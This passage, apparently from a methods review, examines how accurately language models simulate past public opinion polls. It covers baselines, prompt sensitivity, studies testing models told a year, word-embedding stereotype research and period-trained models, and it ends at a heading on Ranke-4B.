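A five-point error may be excellent or useless, depending on how well a researcher could have done without a language model. The simplest alternative is to reuse the nearest earlier survey. Another is to draw a straight line through the results from years with polls, which was 15 points off for 1969 on the question about a woman president. Adding the earlier surveys and a second target year to this example shows why researchers should compare a simulation with both baselines. The figures are for people with an opinion.

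| Target year | Nearest earlier survey | Straight line | Actual poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 54% (from 1955) | 73% (between 1955 and 1974) | 58% |
| 1974 | 58% (from 1969) | 59% (1955 to 1969, extended) | 80% |

For 1969, the earlier survey misses by only 4 points. A model that estimated 66% would easily beat the line but would still be less accurate than reusing the earlier survey's figure. For 1974, both baselines miss by more than 20 points, so even a rough estimate of 70% would improve on them.

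The matching baseline for a test of change is a forecast of no change, which uses one distribution for both years. Saha and colleagues built it from each model's answers to prompts without a date, and it did better than the dated answers where opinion had hardly moved. But one fixed answer cannot be within 0.10 of two surveys that are more than 0.20 apart, because the distance between the surveys can't exceed the sum of their distances from that answer. Questions with large shifts, like the one on army rule, are therefore the best test of whether naming the year has any effect.

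If the simulation uses descriptions of people, the researcher should run the same prompts without them. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) did this with two models on American data and found no consistent overall gain from the descriptions. Comparing the simulation with an ordinary regression on the same background facts is a harder test. The regression must be fitted to real answers, which a historian can take from the nearest year with microdata.

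The smallest error to expect from a simulation is above zero. With microdata, a researcher can estimate it by randomly splitting the real respondents into two halves, measuring the distance between them, and repeating this many times. The estimate is slightly too high because half-samples are noisier than the full poll.

If no poll asked a question, the model's answers can't be compared with a real result, but they can still be checked for consistency with each other. If a model puts support at 20% among men and 40% among women, its figure for everyone must lie between the two. Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026), in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, ran this check on ratings of how harmful various claims were. Only 12 of 96 combinations of model, topic and prompt met the standard of consistency on 80% of the claims. Some failures are forgivable, because a little random variation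 can cause them when the two groups nearly agree. Passing the check doesn't show that the figures are right, but figures that fail it by a wide margin can't describe any real population.

### Matching people and matching totals

A simulation that predicts more individuals correctly can be less accurate about the total. Suppose 60% of every group would answer "yes" and the model's probabilities match this. Answering "yes" for everyone gets the most individuals right, 60%, but gives a topline of 100% "yes". Answering "yes" at random 60% of the time gives the correct topline but gets only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of individuals right.

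*Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (Huang and Lee, 2026) reports a conflict of this kind. Huang and Lee had three models predict, from six facts about each person, how 340 participants in the 2022 General Social Survey had answered two questions about vaccines. They varied where the prompt mentioned the person's party and whether the prompt was casual or laid out like a formal survey record. They scored individual agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and penalises small misses less than large ones.

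Changing the prompt raised kappa in 23 of 24 comparisons, although only seven of the gains were clear after correction for the number of tests. The effect on the distribution was less consistent. On a question about confidence in federal oversight of vaccine safety, the formal prompt had these effects, where a positive change in distance means a worse fit:

| Model | Change in distance from the real distribution |
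|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.074 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.088 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.038 |

These distances are in steps of a three-point scale, so they are twice what they would be on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude's kappa rose by 0.078 with the same change. The result also held under two other formal wordings and when Huang and Lee averaged over the positions of the party label.

This is a small effect in one model, and most of the clear changes in distance were improvements. But it shows that a gain in individual agreement can't replace a test of the distribution. In 8 of the 23 cases where kappa rose, the squared error rose too, because more spread-out predictions also raise kappa.

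Using the same six facts, the regression baseline had a kappa of 0.34 on vaccine safety and 0.48 on federal oversight. With the basic prompt, the models were clearly below it in four of six comparisons. GPT-5.4-mini's answers had only about a quarter of the real variance, while the regression's had 71% and 83%. Because the regression also lost variance, some of the loss comes from making one best guess per person and not from language models as such.

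### How much depends on the analyst's choices

The choice of model can reverse the direction of an error. On vaccine safety, 4% of Huang and Lee's participants disagreed that vaccines are safe. GPT-5.4-mini predicted that nobody would, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted 34%. Giving income as a bracket instead of a dollar amount moved GPT's distribution further from the real one and Claude's closer to it. Some of the distributions also changed when the same prompts were rerun one to two months later, so a result from a hosted model may not be repeatable even with identical settings.

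Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, measured how much such choices can change a result. He simulated 85 people who had completed two psychological scales, one on whether the world is just and one on feelings towards Black and white Americans. He did this in 252 ways, varying the model, its temperature or reasoning effort, the background facts, and whether he asked the questions together or one at a time.

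The real correlation between the scales was 0.26, while the simulated correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. One GPT-3.5 setup gave 0.24 at a temperature of 1, 0.00 at 0.5 and −0.18 at 1.5. Setups that did well on one criterion, such as ranking people correctly, often did badly on another.

The small sample accounts for some of this. When Cummins split the 85 people in half, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24, and the simulations were typically off by 0.26. But in nearly every split, at least one of the 252 setups was more accurate than the human half, so a researcher who tried many setups and reported only the best could almost always have claimed success.

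He then repeated the study in which Argyle and colleagues used GPT-3 to predict a person's answer to one survey question from their other answers. Across 66 reasonable alternative setups, the correlation between the human and simulated patterns of association ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, so the original study's close match is only one of the results that reasonable setups can produce.

Crainic, Yee and Koh, in *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, varied the model, persona, question framing and other settings for three questions from the 2024 American National Election Studies. The difference between the parties had a consistent direction in 95% of setups on two questions and 83% on the other. The size of the answers depended most on the framing for gun control and on the model for the other two questions. A claim that one group was more opposed than another in 1949 is therefore safer than a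 claim about how many points apart they were.

### What to settle before looking at the poll

A pollster can't cheaply rerun a survey until it gives the desired answer, but someone with a simulation can do it in an afternoon. The protection is to write down these choices first:

1. The claim, and the one score that will decide it. Other scores can go in the report but can't replace it after a disappointing result.
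2. The exact model version, the temperature or reasoning setting, and the dates of the queries. A downloadable model is preferable because the developer can't change it between runs.
3. The full prompt, including the poll's original wording, the order of the options, and the order and format of the background facts.
4. The method of getting percentages. For a topline from a chat model this should normally be a stated distribution. If the study needs individuals, the plan should give the number of simulated respondents.
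5. The treatment of refusals, "don't know" answers, and pairs of years for which the model gives the same distribution.
6. The baselines, and how far the model has to beat them. The margin should be larger than sampling error could explain.
7. Two separate sets of questions, one for improving the prompt and one for the test. Several versions of the same question belong in the same set.
8. A list of other reasonable setups to run on the test questions, with a promise to report all of them.

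The last item matters most for retrodiction, where there is no poll to check the setups against. If twenty reasonable setups put support for some policy in 1941 anywhere between 30 and 60%, the estimate should be a range at least that wide.

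## How present-day models do when told the year

The simplest way to simulate past opinion is to name the year in the prompt, and two large studies from 2026 measured how well this works for the last few decades. Present-day models usually come fairly close to a country's survey results in at least one year, and they often get the direction of a large change right. They are much worse at estimating how far opinion moved and when.

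### Chrono-sampling

*Chrono-Sampling* (Tamaki and Littvay, 2024) used data from the American National Election Studies to simulate respondents from as far back as the Reagan era. Its prompts combined "time-gating", which is meant to restrict the model to what people knew in the chosen period, with "Clio contexts", which give each simulated respondent a detailed backstory.

Tamaki and Littvay's main result is about relationships between answers. In the real surveys, people's views of how the economy has done and how it will do shift as politics and economic conditions change, and the simulated views shifted in similar ways.

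This is a fairly easy case because a model can infer roughly when people felt gloomy from the dates of recessions and which party held the White House. Matching such relationships also doesn't show that the overall percentages are right, as Argyle's results with GPT-3 illustrate. Tamaki and Littvay call their work a pilot study, and it gives little reason to trust a simulated percentage for 1984.

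Wu, Xi and Xie, in *LLM Survey Framework*, used dated prompts to simulate a survey of inflation expectations at more than 50 dates going back to 1990. The human survey they started from has only ten waves, all between 2018 and 2023, so most of the simulated dates have no counterpart in it. The simulated series is useful only if the model's answers change between 1990 and 2020 as people's expectations did.

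### Two tests of change

Saha and colleagues tested how well models do when told the year, as did Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*. Both teams asked models to state the distribution of answers, then compared it with surveys that had asked the same questions in the same countries in different years.

| | Saha and colleagues | Daryani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
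| Countries | 72 | 40 |
| Surveys | World Values Survey, 1995–2022, and International Social Survey Programme, 1985–2022 | World Values Survey, about 1999–2023 |
| Unit of comparison | One question in one country in two years (10,360 pairs from 408 questions) | A country's position on a two-axis map in three or four years |
| Models | Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3.8-Flash, DeepSeek-V3 | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen3.6-Plus |

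Saha and colleagues sorted the pairs by observed shift. They used only the three quarters of questions that each model predicted best when given no year, which left 7,767 pairs per model.

Daryani and colleagues used the Inglehart–Welzel map, a standard summary of the World Values Survey. One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and combines answers about God, abortion, national pride, respect for authority and the qualities children should learn. The other runs from survival to self-expression values and combines answers about trust in other people, happiness, homosexuality, signing petitions, and whether free speech and a say in government matter more than order and stable prices. The researchers standardised the answers and averaged them on each axis, in the same way for surveys and models. For scale, the average country lies 0.40 units from the centre of the map.

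### Accurate for one year, rarely for both

When the prompt named only the country, the four models placed it an average of 0.15 units (Gemini) to 0.24 units (Qwen) from its newest survey position. They missed by 0.49 to 0.62 units when the prompt described only "a population of adults", so they encode a good deal of information about how countries differ.

Getting two years right is harder than getting one right. Saha and colleagues counted an answer as accurate if its Wasserstein distance from the survey was at most 0.10. The table gives the percentage of pairs for which both answers were accurate. For the last column, they used the answer the model gave when it wasn't told a year for both years.

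| Observed shift | All pairs | GPT-5.4 | Other five models | Undated answer, all six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable (up to 0.03) | 2,607 | 80.3% | 54.3–68.3% | 64–88% |
| Moderate (0.03 to 0.10) | 5,535 | 66.4% | 44.4–56.2% | 48–68% |
| Strong (0.10 to 0.20) | 1,828 | 37.0% | 22.8–31.1% | 16–25% |
| Very strong (0.20 or more) | 390 | 19.5% | 9.7–18.5% | 0% |

For stable and moderate pairs, nearly four-fifths of the total, a researcher would have done better to leave the year out of the prompt.

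A historian who has the older survey could also reuse its results for the newer year. By definition, the older survey is within 0.10 of the newer one for every stable and moderate pair, and these make up 77% of the pairs in Llama's filtered set. The models' answers for the newer year were within 0.10 for roughly 62% (Qwen3.5) to 80% (GPT-5.4) of pairs. Only GPT-5.4 was more accurate than the older survey, and only narrowly, even though the filter had removed the questions each model knew least about.

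In 80 to 87% of the pairs where opinion moved, both of a model's answers were closer to the same year's survey. In only 9 to 15% was each answer closer to the survey from its own year. This pattern partly reflects errors in level, so it doesn't prove that the models ignore the date. Suppose opinion rises by 0.05 and a model reproduces the whole rise but starts 0.08 too high. Both of its answers are then closer to the newer survey. This can easily happen when shifts are moderate, as they were in about 70% of these pairs. The very strong shifts are better evidence, and both answers were still closer to the same year's survey in 67 to 79% of those pairs.

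### Direction and size

For large changes, the two halves of a pair usually differed in the right direction but by too little.

| Observed shift | Same answer for both years | Median shift ratio, when the answers differ | Median cosine similarity, when the answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 16–56% | 0.60–0.95 | 0.21–0.50 |
| Strong | 12–46% | 0.38–0.50 | 0.71–0.88 |
| Very strong | 10–33% | 0.26–0.40 | 0.84–0.92 |

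When public opinion shifted very strongly, the models that changed their answers moved them in nearly the right direction, but only about a third as far as the public moved. If unchanged answers count as zero, no model's median ratio of its own shift to the public's exceeds 0.46 in any row.

Some of the fall in the ratio is arithmetic, since a model that moved every answer by 0.05 would score 1.0 where the public moved by 0.05 and 0.2 where the public moved by 0.25. The ratio also makes models that often repeat their answers look better, because repeated answers are left out of the median. GPT-5.4 repeated its answer least often but had the lowest ratio for very strong shifts, partly because its many small adjustments count towards the median.

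Daryani and colleagues found a smaller shortfall. In the ten countries that moved steadily in one direction, the models reproduced between 45% (Claude) and 68% (Qwen) of the real distance moved. The overall direction of the simulated change was within 90 degrees of the true direction for 83 to 92% of the countries that moved, and within 45 degrees for 50 to 69%. Their models are mostly newer, but their method probably explains some of the difference too, since averaging several questions cancels errors on individual ones.

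Scaling up every simulated change by the same factor would make many of them less accurate, because the models don't undershoot consistently. Across all four models and the 36 countries where opinion moved noticeably, the median ratio of simulated to actual change was 0.76, but a quarter of the ratios were below 0.44 and a quarter were above 1.23, including one in ten above 1.7.

The models also simulated change where the surveys found little. In Saha and colleagues' stable pairs, where the surveys differed by no more than sampling error could explain, 30 to 36% of simulated shifts were larger than 0.03. All four of Daryani's models showed more change than the surveys did in the four most stable countries (Russia, Colombia, the Philippines and Cyprus), though four countries are too few to prove much.

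### Timing and reversals

Most countries on the map moved towards secular and self-expression values over these two decades. A model could get most directions right by moving every country that way, so Daryani and colleagues tested whether the models get the timing of each country's change right.

They split each country's path into steps from one survey to the next, compared each simulated step with the real step for the same years using cosine similarity, and averaged the results. They then shuffled the simulated steps and repeated the comparison, so that a model's step for 2005 to 2012 might be compared with the country's real step for 2012 to 2017. Shuffling keeps the model's general direction but breaks the link to particular years. The timing signal is the resulting drop in similarity, which should be about zero for a model that reproduces only the general trend.

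| | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Qwen3.6-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of real change, ten steady countries | 56% | 45% | 58% | 68% |
| Timing signal, 36 countries | 0.123 | 0.085 | 0.049 | 0.003 |
| Timing signal, 14 countries with four surveys | 0.204 | 0.158 | 0.101 | 0.028 |
| Reversals reproduced, out of six | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Among the 36 countries, only Gemini's and Claude's timing signals were distinguishable from zero, and Claude's only just. The 14 countries with four surveys allow a better test, because a country with three surveys has only two changes between surveys to swap. In those 14, GPT's signal was also clear. When the researchers dropped nine countries with missing questions, only Gemini's signal remained distinguishable from zero. Qwen simulated the largest changes in the steady countries but had no timing signal in any version of the test, so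 its larger changes were no evidence of better historical knowledge.

Six countries (India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe) reversed direction on the map, giving the four models 24 chances to reproduce a reversal. Daryani and colleagues counted a reversal as reproduced if the model's path turned by at least 120 degrees at the right survey and covered at least half the real distance around that turn. Seven cases met the first condition, and four met both: Claude and GPT for Japan, GPT for Indonesia, and Gemini for Jordan. Claude's path for Zimbabwe turned at the right survey but covered only 19% of the real distance.

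Even seven sharp turns are weak evidence, because if each step pointed in a random direction, a third of the 24 turns, or eight, would be 120 degrees or more. A retrodiction from one of these models would be least reliable when opinion changed course, and those are the years a historian might care about most.

### Which year an undated answer fits

The two studies' findings seem to conflict on which period a model's answers reflect when the prompt gives no year. Daryani and colleagues report that, averaged over countries, every model's undated answers fit the newest survey best. They cite an earlier study by Liu, Kaneko and Chu, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, which compared models with the last three waves of the World Values Survey. In the five countries whose opinions the models matched well, they matched the newest wave best. Saha and colleagues, however, found that undated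 answers were closest to the newest survey for only 46 to 48% of questions, and closest to the oldest for 37 to 38%.

Counting Daryani's countries one at a time removes most of the disagreement. The last row below, calculated from the survey dates, shows the result of picking one of each country's surveys at random.

| | Newest survey is the closest | Average lag behind the newest survey |
|---|---|---|
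| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 56% | 4.5 years |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 58% | 4.7 years |
| GPT-5.5 | 42% | 6.0 years |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36% | 7.0 years |
| Random choice | 30% | about 8 years |

The lag is doubtful evidence that the models' picture of each country is several years out of date, which is how Daryani and colleagues read it. As the random row suggests, any error in placing a country adds to the lag, because the closest survey can be the newest one or an older one but never a future one. On average, Claude placed countries 0.180 units from their newest surveys and 0.184 from the ones before, which is practically a tie. Three of the four models also placed countries too far towards self-expression. Most countries were moving in that direction, so an out-of-date picture should not place them far enough along.

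Saha's figures are also close to chance. When a question had two surveys, the newer one was closer to Llama's undated answer 55% of the time, against 50% for a random choice. When a question had three or more, the newest was the closest 36% of the time, against 31%. Undated answers lean towards recent opinion, but only slightly on single questions. The lean is easier to see on the map, where each position averages several questions and the researchers left out countries that hardly moved.

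### What naming the year adds

Telling models the year made almost no difference on average. In Saha and colleagues' tests, it reduced the error for 20 to 44% of answers and increased it for a similar share. In Daryani's tests, naming the year of the newest survey changed the average distance from that survey by less than 0.01 units.

The exception was older surveys taken before a very strong shift in opinion, where naming the year reduced the error for all six of Saha's models by 0.03 to 0.05. The effect is real but small, given that opinion had moved by at least 0.20. Naming the newer year in the same pairs had no consistent benefit. Daryani and colleagues ran their comparison only for the newest survey, so the studies agree where they overlap.

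Small changes in wording can affect the answers about as much as changing the date. Saha and colleagues gave Llama two alternative instructions, one about a nationally representative survey and one about 100 adults. With the question and year unchanged, the answers moved by 0.06 to 0.07 on average. The main findings held under all three instructions, so the weakness isn't specific to one prompt. But a simulated shift of 0.05 between 1990 and 2010 is smaller than this wording effect, so it is weak evidence of a change in opinion.

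### Topics and regions

Accuracy varied widely by subject, which the averages don't show. For strong and very strong shifts in the International Social Survey Programme, the models were accurate in both years for 40% of pairs about the family but only 20% about social inequality. In the World Values Survey, the lowest figure was 17%, for democracy and political engagement. Democracy had been one of the best topics when opinion was stable, at 71%, so a researcher who validated a model on a few stable years would have considered it a safe subject.

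The models also predicted the direction of change better for the family than for democracy, social inequality and work. When they changed their answers in pairs with large shifts, they moved them the right way 94% of the time for the family, but only 45 to 52% of the time for the other three subjects, which is about the level of chance. On those three subjects, they also often gave the same answer for both years.

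The regional pattern is similar. In the World Values Survey, the models were about equally accurate on stable opinion in Western countries, the Middle East and North Africa, and sub-Saharan Africa (71 to 73%). For large shifts, accuracy fell to 35% in Western countries, 19% in sub-Saharan Africa, 16% in the Middle East and North Africa, and 16% in South and Southeast Asia. The gap between Western countries and other regions was much smaller in the International Social Survey Programme (30% versus 23 to 29%), but that survey covers the poorest regions thinly.

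Scarce text may explain some of this, but probably not all of it. Thailand, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan were four of the five countries that Daryani's models placed least accurately, and most of the countries in that group have plenty of text online in their own languages. The models placed Iran most accurately.

### Why the simulated public moves too little

*Undated training text* is the simplest explanation. A sentence such as "Indians are deeply religious" could come from 1995 or 2020, and much of what people write about national attitudes has no date. A model trained on such text would learn a mix of attitudes from different years and give much the same answer for each year. This fits the many identical answers, and the undated answers that are nearly as close to old surveys as to new ones. It doesn't explain why the models got the direction right often on the family but seldom on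 democracy.

*A general rule of modernisation* explains that better. If a model has learned that societies become more secular and tolerant with time, it can apply the rule to any country and year. It will do well on questions about the family, where change mostly followed the rule, and badly on subjects where opinion has no usual direction of change. It will also miss reversals and predict change in countries where opinion was stable, though some of that added change may come from sensitivity to the wording of the prompt. Qwen3.6-Plus fit this pattern almost exactly. Gemini's timing signal shows that at least one model has learned something more specific.

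Leaked hindsight is less likely to be the main cause than one might expect. *Time Machine Experiments* notes that prompts are especially unreliable at removing later knowledge when it is only causally related to the question. If such knowledge were the main cause, both answers in a pair should usually be closer to the newer survey. Among pairs where opinion moved, both answers were closer to the newer survey in 41 to 45% and closer to the older one in 38 to 42%. Recall doesn't seem to have much effect either, since a model that had memorised both surveys would have got the size of the change right.

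Chat training might push answers towards views that sound tolerant today. Three of Daryani's four models overstated self-expression, which is consistent with this, but three of the four also made countries slightly too traditional on the other axis. The obvious test would be to compare a chat model with its base version, which neither team did.

I think the evidence points mainly to undated text plus a crude rule about modernisation, but no experiment has yet separated them.

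Newer models may do better. GPT-5.4 was accurate in both years more often than GPT-4o at every size of shift and repeated its answer far less often, although the changes it estimated were still too small. Neither study includes GPT-6 Astra. Both asked for bare percentages, and Saha and colleagues limited replies to 120 tokens, too few to reason about what a country was like in 1996. Daryani and colleagues note that the models may have historical knowledge that a date in the prompt fails to bring out. A simple next experiment would be to have a model describe the country in each year first, then estimate both years' answers side by side.

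## How models trained on the text of a period do

A model trained only on a period's own writing has no later knowledge to suppress, so it might avoid the small, badly timed changes in opinion that present-day models produce when told the year. But it learns from what people printed, which may differ from what they told interviewers. No published study appears to have put poll questions to a model trained from scratch on text up to the same years and compared its percentages with the poll's. The available evidence is indirect and suggests that period text contains noisy information about the attitudes of its time, mainly about which groups or traits ranked higher.

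### Stereotypes in word vectors

The earliest evidence comes from a simpler tool than a language model. A word embedding gives each word a vector, a list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018), in *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, used separate embeddings for the American text of each decade from the 1910s to the 1990s. They averaged the vectors of words such as "she" and "female" to get a point f, and did the same with men's words to get a point m. For any job or adjective w, they then calculated

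bias(w) = distance from w to m − distance from w to f,

which is positive when the word lies closer to the women's words. The method works for ethnic groups too, with typical surnames in place of "she" and "he".

They checked the results against three outside records. The census gave women's share of each occupation. In studies from 1977 and 1990, people had rated how strongly they associated adjectives with men or women. In 1933, 1951 and 1969, Princeton students had picked the traits they thought typical of various peoples, including the Chinese. The table gives r², the share of the variation in one measure that a linear fit to the other explains.

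| Outside record | Text | r² |
|---|---|---|
| Women's share of occupations, 2015 | Google News | 0.499 |
| Women's share of occupations, each decade | Same decade | at least 0.123 |
| Gender ratings of 230 adjectives, 1977 and 1990 | 1970s and 1990s | at least 0.095 |
| Students' stereotypes of Chinese people, 1933–1969 | Same decade | 0.146 |
| Change in those stereotypes, 1933 to 1969 | Change between the decades | 0.472 |

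Most of these links are weak. An r² of 0.095 leaves nine-tenths of the variation in the ratings unexplained. The last link looks much stronger, and it concerns change, which present-day models handle badly. But its p-value of 0.014 implies that it rests on only about twelve adjectives, and with so few the true r² could be anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.8. In addition, the people surveyed were Princeton undergraduates, who had a lot in common with the people who wrote books, so a match with their views doesn't show that the text reflects what mill workers thought.

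Two other results support the method more strongly. The first suggests that text reflects attitudes as well as facts. Some jobs have a more feminine or masculine image than census data on who holds them would predict. Garg and colleagues measured this difference in modern people's ratings of occupations and in the Google News embedding, and the two measures correlated at 0.81.

The text and the polls also roughly agree on when attitudes changed. In the text, the links between adjectives and gender changed more between the 1960s and the 1970s than between any other neighbouring decades. In the polls, support for a woman president hardly moved between 1955 and 1969, then rose by 24 points in five years. This is only one match on a broad subject, but none of the present-day models given the year produced a strong signal of when opinion changed.

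An embedding still can't produce a poll result. Both r² figures for the Chinese stereotypes would have been the same if the students in all three surveys had picked every trait half as often. The method supports claims about public debate better than claims about how many people held a view. Public debate is the middle level of the ladder in *What Do Historical Language Models Model?*.

### Small models trained further on old text

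Unlike embeddings, language models can answer questions, so a natural next step is to check whether they absorb the same information. In *Comparing Gender Bias in Lexical Semantics and World Knowledge*, Ge, Gu and colleagues further trained four small models from 2018 and 2019 on 30.6 million words of American text from the 1990s. They then repeated Garg's measurement with word vectors from inside each model and compared the results with the adjective ratings and census from 1990.

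An ordinary embedding trained only on the 1990s text had an r² of 0.099 for adjectives and 0.284 for occupations. After the extra training, BERT was the only one of the four models to beat the embedding on both. When the researchers used single layers (the successive stages of a model's calculation), only the first five of BERT's twelve beat it on both. BERT learns by filling in missing words. GPT-2, which predicts the next word as the models behind simulated respondents do, gained the least.

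BERT's advantage may be partly luck, because Ge and colleagues chose its best layers after seeing results for every layer of four models. GPT-2's poor result is also weak evidence of how such a model would answer a survey, because the researchers fed in each word alone, and a model that predicts the next word depends on the words before it.

*When More Data Is Not Enough*, a 2026 conference abstract, extends this work to many decades. Its researchers trained BERT further on text from single decades between the 1910s and the 2010s, then compared each version with a gender survey from the 1950s. The abstract reports that text from the survey's own years does not necessarily give the best match, although advocates of period text hope it will. Adding more decades of text didn't steadily improve the match either.

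The abstract explains the pattern as language reflecting social change late and unevenly, but noise could also produce it. With 230 adjectives and an r² of about 0.1, as in Garg's test, the true r² could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.18, so the wrong decade could easily have a higher r² than the right one.

A second finding in the abstract weakens the earlier comparisons with the census. The researchers compared every version of BERT with women's share of occupations in the 1950s, 1970s and 1990s. The three curves had nearly the same shape, so a version that matched the jobs of one decade relatively well also matched those of the others, probably because nursing stayed mostly female and carpentry mostly male throughout. A model can therefore match the census of 1950 without having learned anything specific to 1950, so a test of period attitudes needs questions on which public opinion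 changed.

Further training also seems to teach some things better than others. On the *Chronologic* benchmark, Underwood and colleagues tested a modern 7-billion-parameter model they had fine-tuned on period text. When they scored models by the probability given to the real answer, their model came close to Talkie-1930 at filling gaps in old texts (36% against 40%). It fell much further behind on passages that had to suit a particular writer's outlook (15% against 25%), which is closer to what a simulated respondent has to do.

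### A model from just before the pandemic

GPT-3 is unintentionally a period-trained model because its training text ended in October 2019, just before the COVID-19 pandemic. The text therefore contained no polls about pandemic masks or lockdowns and no record of how the argument over them turned out. *In Silico Sociology* (Kozlowski, Kwon and Evans, 2024) used the model to test whether the split between American liberals and conservatives over the pandemic was already implicit in the politics of 2019.

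Each prompt began with a speaker who was either "a strong conservative and a lifelong Republican" or "a strong liberal and a lifelong Democrat". It then mentioned the pandemic, introduced one of 49 issues, and stopped mid-sentence, with words such as "I believe this is a". Variations in wording brought the total to 179 questions, and GPT-3 completed each one 500 times for each speaker. A program then scored whether each completion was closer in meaning to "good idea" or "bad idea".

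The simulated liberals and conservatives differed in the same direction as real ones in 84% of cases. Simulated liberals were more in favor of vaccines, mask mandates and closing businesses. For 35 of 37 questions about issues already familiar in 2019, such as abortion and gun control, most wordings produced a difference in the right direction.

This is the best evidence so far that a model can accurately describe opinion on a question nobody had yet asked, because neither recall nor leakage can explain the result. The result was also less obvious than it seems now. Kozlowski and colleagues point out that psychologists had linked conservatism with fear of threat and contamination, and that Republicans had worried more than Democrats about Ebola in 2014.

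But matching the direction of a difference is a low bar. Suppose 85% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans support a measure.

| | Democrats | Republicans | Gap | Both together, if equally numerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 85% | 60% | 25 points | 72.5% |
| Model A | 95% | 5% | 90 points | 50% |
| Model B | 40% | 38% | 2 points | 39% |

Both invented models get the direction right. Model A greatly exaggerates a moderate disagreement between the parties, and Model B shows most people in both parties opposing something that most of them actually support. A reader can't use the 84% figure to tell either model from an accurate one.

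GPT-3's answers could not easily supply the missing percentages either, because the prompts described only committed partisans, who had voted for Trump or Clinton and thought the other party "a disaster for this country". The gap between the two sides also depended on the wording. On the familiar issues, asking for a speaker's "stance" usually gave answers near the middle, while asking for an "opinion" widened the gap.

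Chance is also too easy a baseline. Many of the questions were variations on masks, vaccines and lockdowns, and a simple rule that liberals favour government protection while conservatives favour personal choice would get most of them right. Comparing GPT-3 with that rule would show whether it had learned anything more detailed about the two groups. Its mistakes suggest that its picture of them differed from the rule, since the simulated conservatives were more afraid of the virus than the simulated liberals and more willing to require proof of vaccination on planes and in restaurants.

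Kozlowski and colleagues suggest that such mistakes may occur where history departed from the course that earlier debate implied. In the simulation, conservatives who feared the virus often described it as a foreign weapon, and liberals who didn't fear it trusted scientists to deal with it. This interpretation makes the model hard to fault, because a correct answer counts as evidence that the split was predictable and a wrong one as evidence that events intervened. The polls can't test the interpretation because they were conducted after politicians had taken sides. As Kozlowski and colleagues acknowledge, there is no record of what Americans would have thought about COVID-19 in 2019.

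### Film characters answer the World Values Survey

Period text may also misrepresent a public because of how writers use characters. In *Narrative Sharpens Gender Gaps*, Chi, Jamalova and colleagues (2026) built simulated respondents from 734 lead characters in 160 American films released between 1990 and 2019. They collected each character's lines and actions from the script and had a language model summarise them from the viewpoints of a psychologist, a linguist and a sociologist. GPT-5-mini then answered three World Values Survey questions as the character: whether men have more right to scarce jobs, whether they make better political leaders, and whether university matters more for boys.

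Among real Americans, men and women differed only modestly on these questions, and the gap was fairly stable. Male and female film characters differed much more, and their answers swung more from decade to decade without following a trend. Chi and colleagues think this is because drama needs heroes with admirable values and villains with bad ones.

The levels were also wrong, in different directions for different questions. On a five-point scale, the characters were more egalitarian than the public by 0.77 points on the leaders question and 1.21 on the university question, but less egalitarian by 1.57 on the jobs question. Since the scale has four steps, the Wasserstein distance for the jobs question must average at least 1.57 / 4, or 0.39. That is nearly four times the 0.10 that Saha and colleagues allowed for an accurate answer.

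The wide gender gap may not come entirely from the films. GPT-5-mini is a present-day model with its own assumptions, and Chi and colleagues haven't yet separated those from the content of the scripts. Their prompt left out gender but included the character's name, which usually reveals it. A useful control would be to give the model only the name, age and year. If the wide gap remained, it would come mostly from GPT-5-mini.

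If drama in the training text causes models to exaggerate differences between groups, a model trained on a lot of fiction could do so even without any text from after the period. Weighting the sample can't correct this exaggeration.

### Old Gallup questions and Talkie-1930

The "Time Machine" study comes closest to the missing comparison, because it put old poll questions to Talkie-1930. But the study was meant to test whether talking to a model from the past changes how people today see the past, not to measure opinion in 1930.

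In *Time Machine Experiments*, 240 people in the United States and Britain talked to either Talkie or the present-day model GPT-5.5, then predicted how that model would complete sentences about moral questions. The researchers adapted twelve sentences from Gallup and General Social Survey questions. The 1936 question about working wives became an unfinished sentence about a wife who takes a job although her husband earns enough for both, with blanks for the verdict and the reason.

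Participants got up to five points for matching the verdict and reason in a reference answer, which came from the model itself. Someone who predicted Talkie perfectly would get full marks even if Talkie were completely wrong about 1930. The average scores, 4.27 for Talkie and 4.43 for GPT-5.5, therefore measure how predictable each model was.

The main result doesn't depend on Talkie's accuracy either. After talking to Talkie, people lowered their rating of how much people valued kindness and honesty a century ago from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale, while the GPT-5.5 group's rating fell by only 0.15. A model that exaggerated the prejudices of 1930 might have lowered the rating further.

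The researchers made one comparison with polls, as an afterthought. Talkie's usual verdict agreed with the majority in the oldest available Gallup poll on five of eight questions, or five of seven if abortion is excluded because Gallup had asked about a specific case. Coin tosses would match at least five of eight 36% of the time, and at least five of seven 23% of the time. The oldest poll on a question could be from as late as 1969, so a disagreement may mean that opinion had changed since 1930. The researchers therefore treat the result as evidence about the model's "voice" and not as a test against opinion in its own era.

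They drew 25 answers from Talkie for each question and used them to find its most common verdict. Those answers also give a rough percentage for each verdict, with a standard error of up to 10 points, which could have been part of a better test. But the percentage would still describe one unnamed speaker, not a cross-section of Americans.

### A direct test with Ranke-4B

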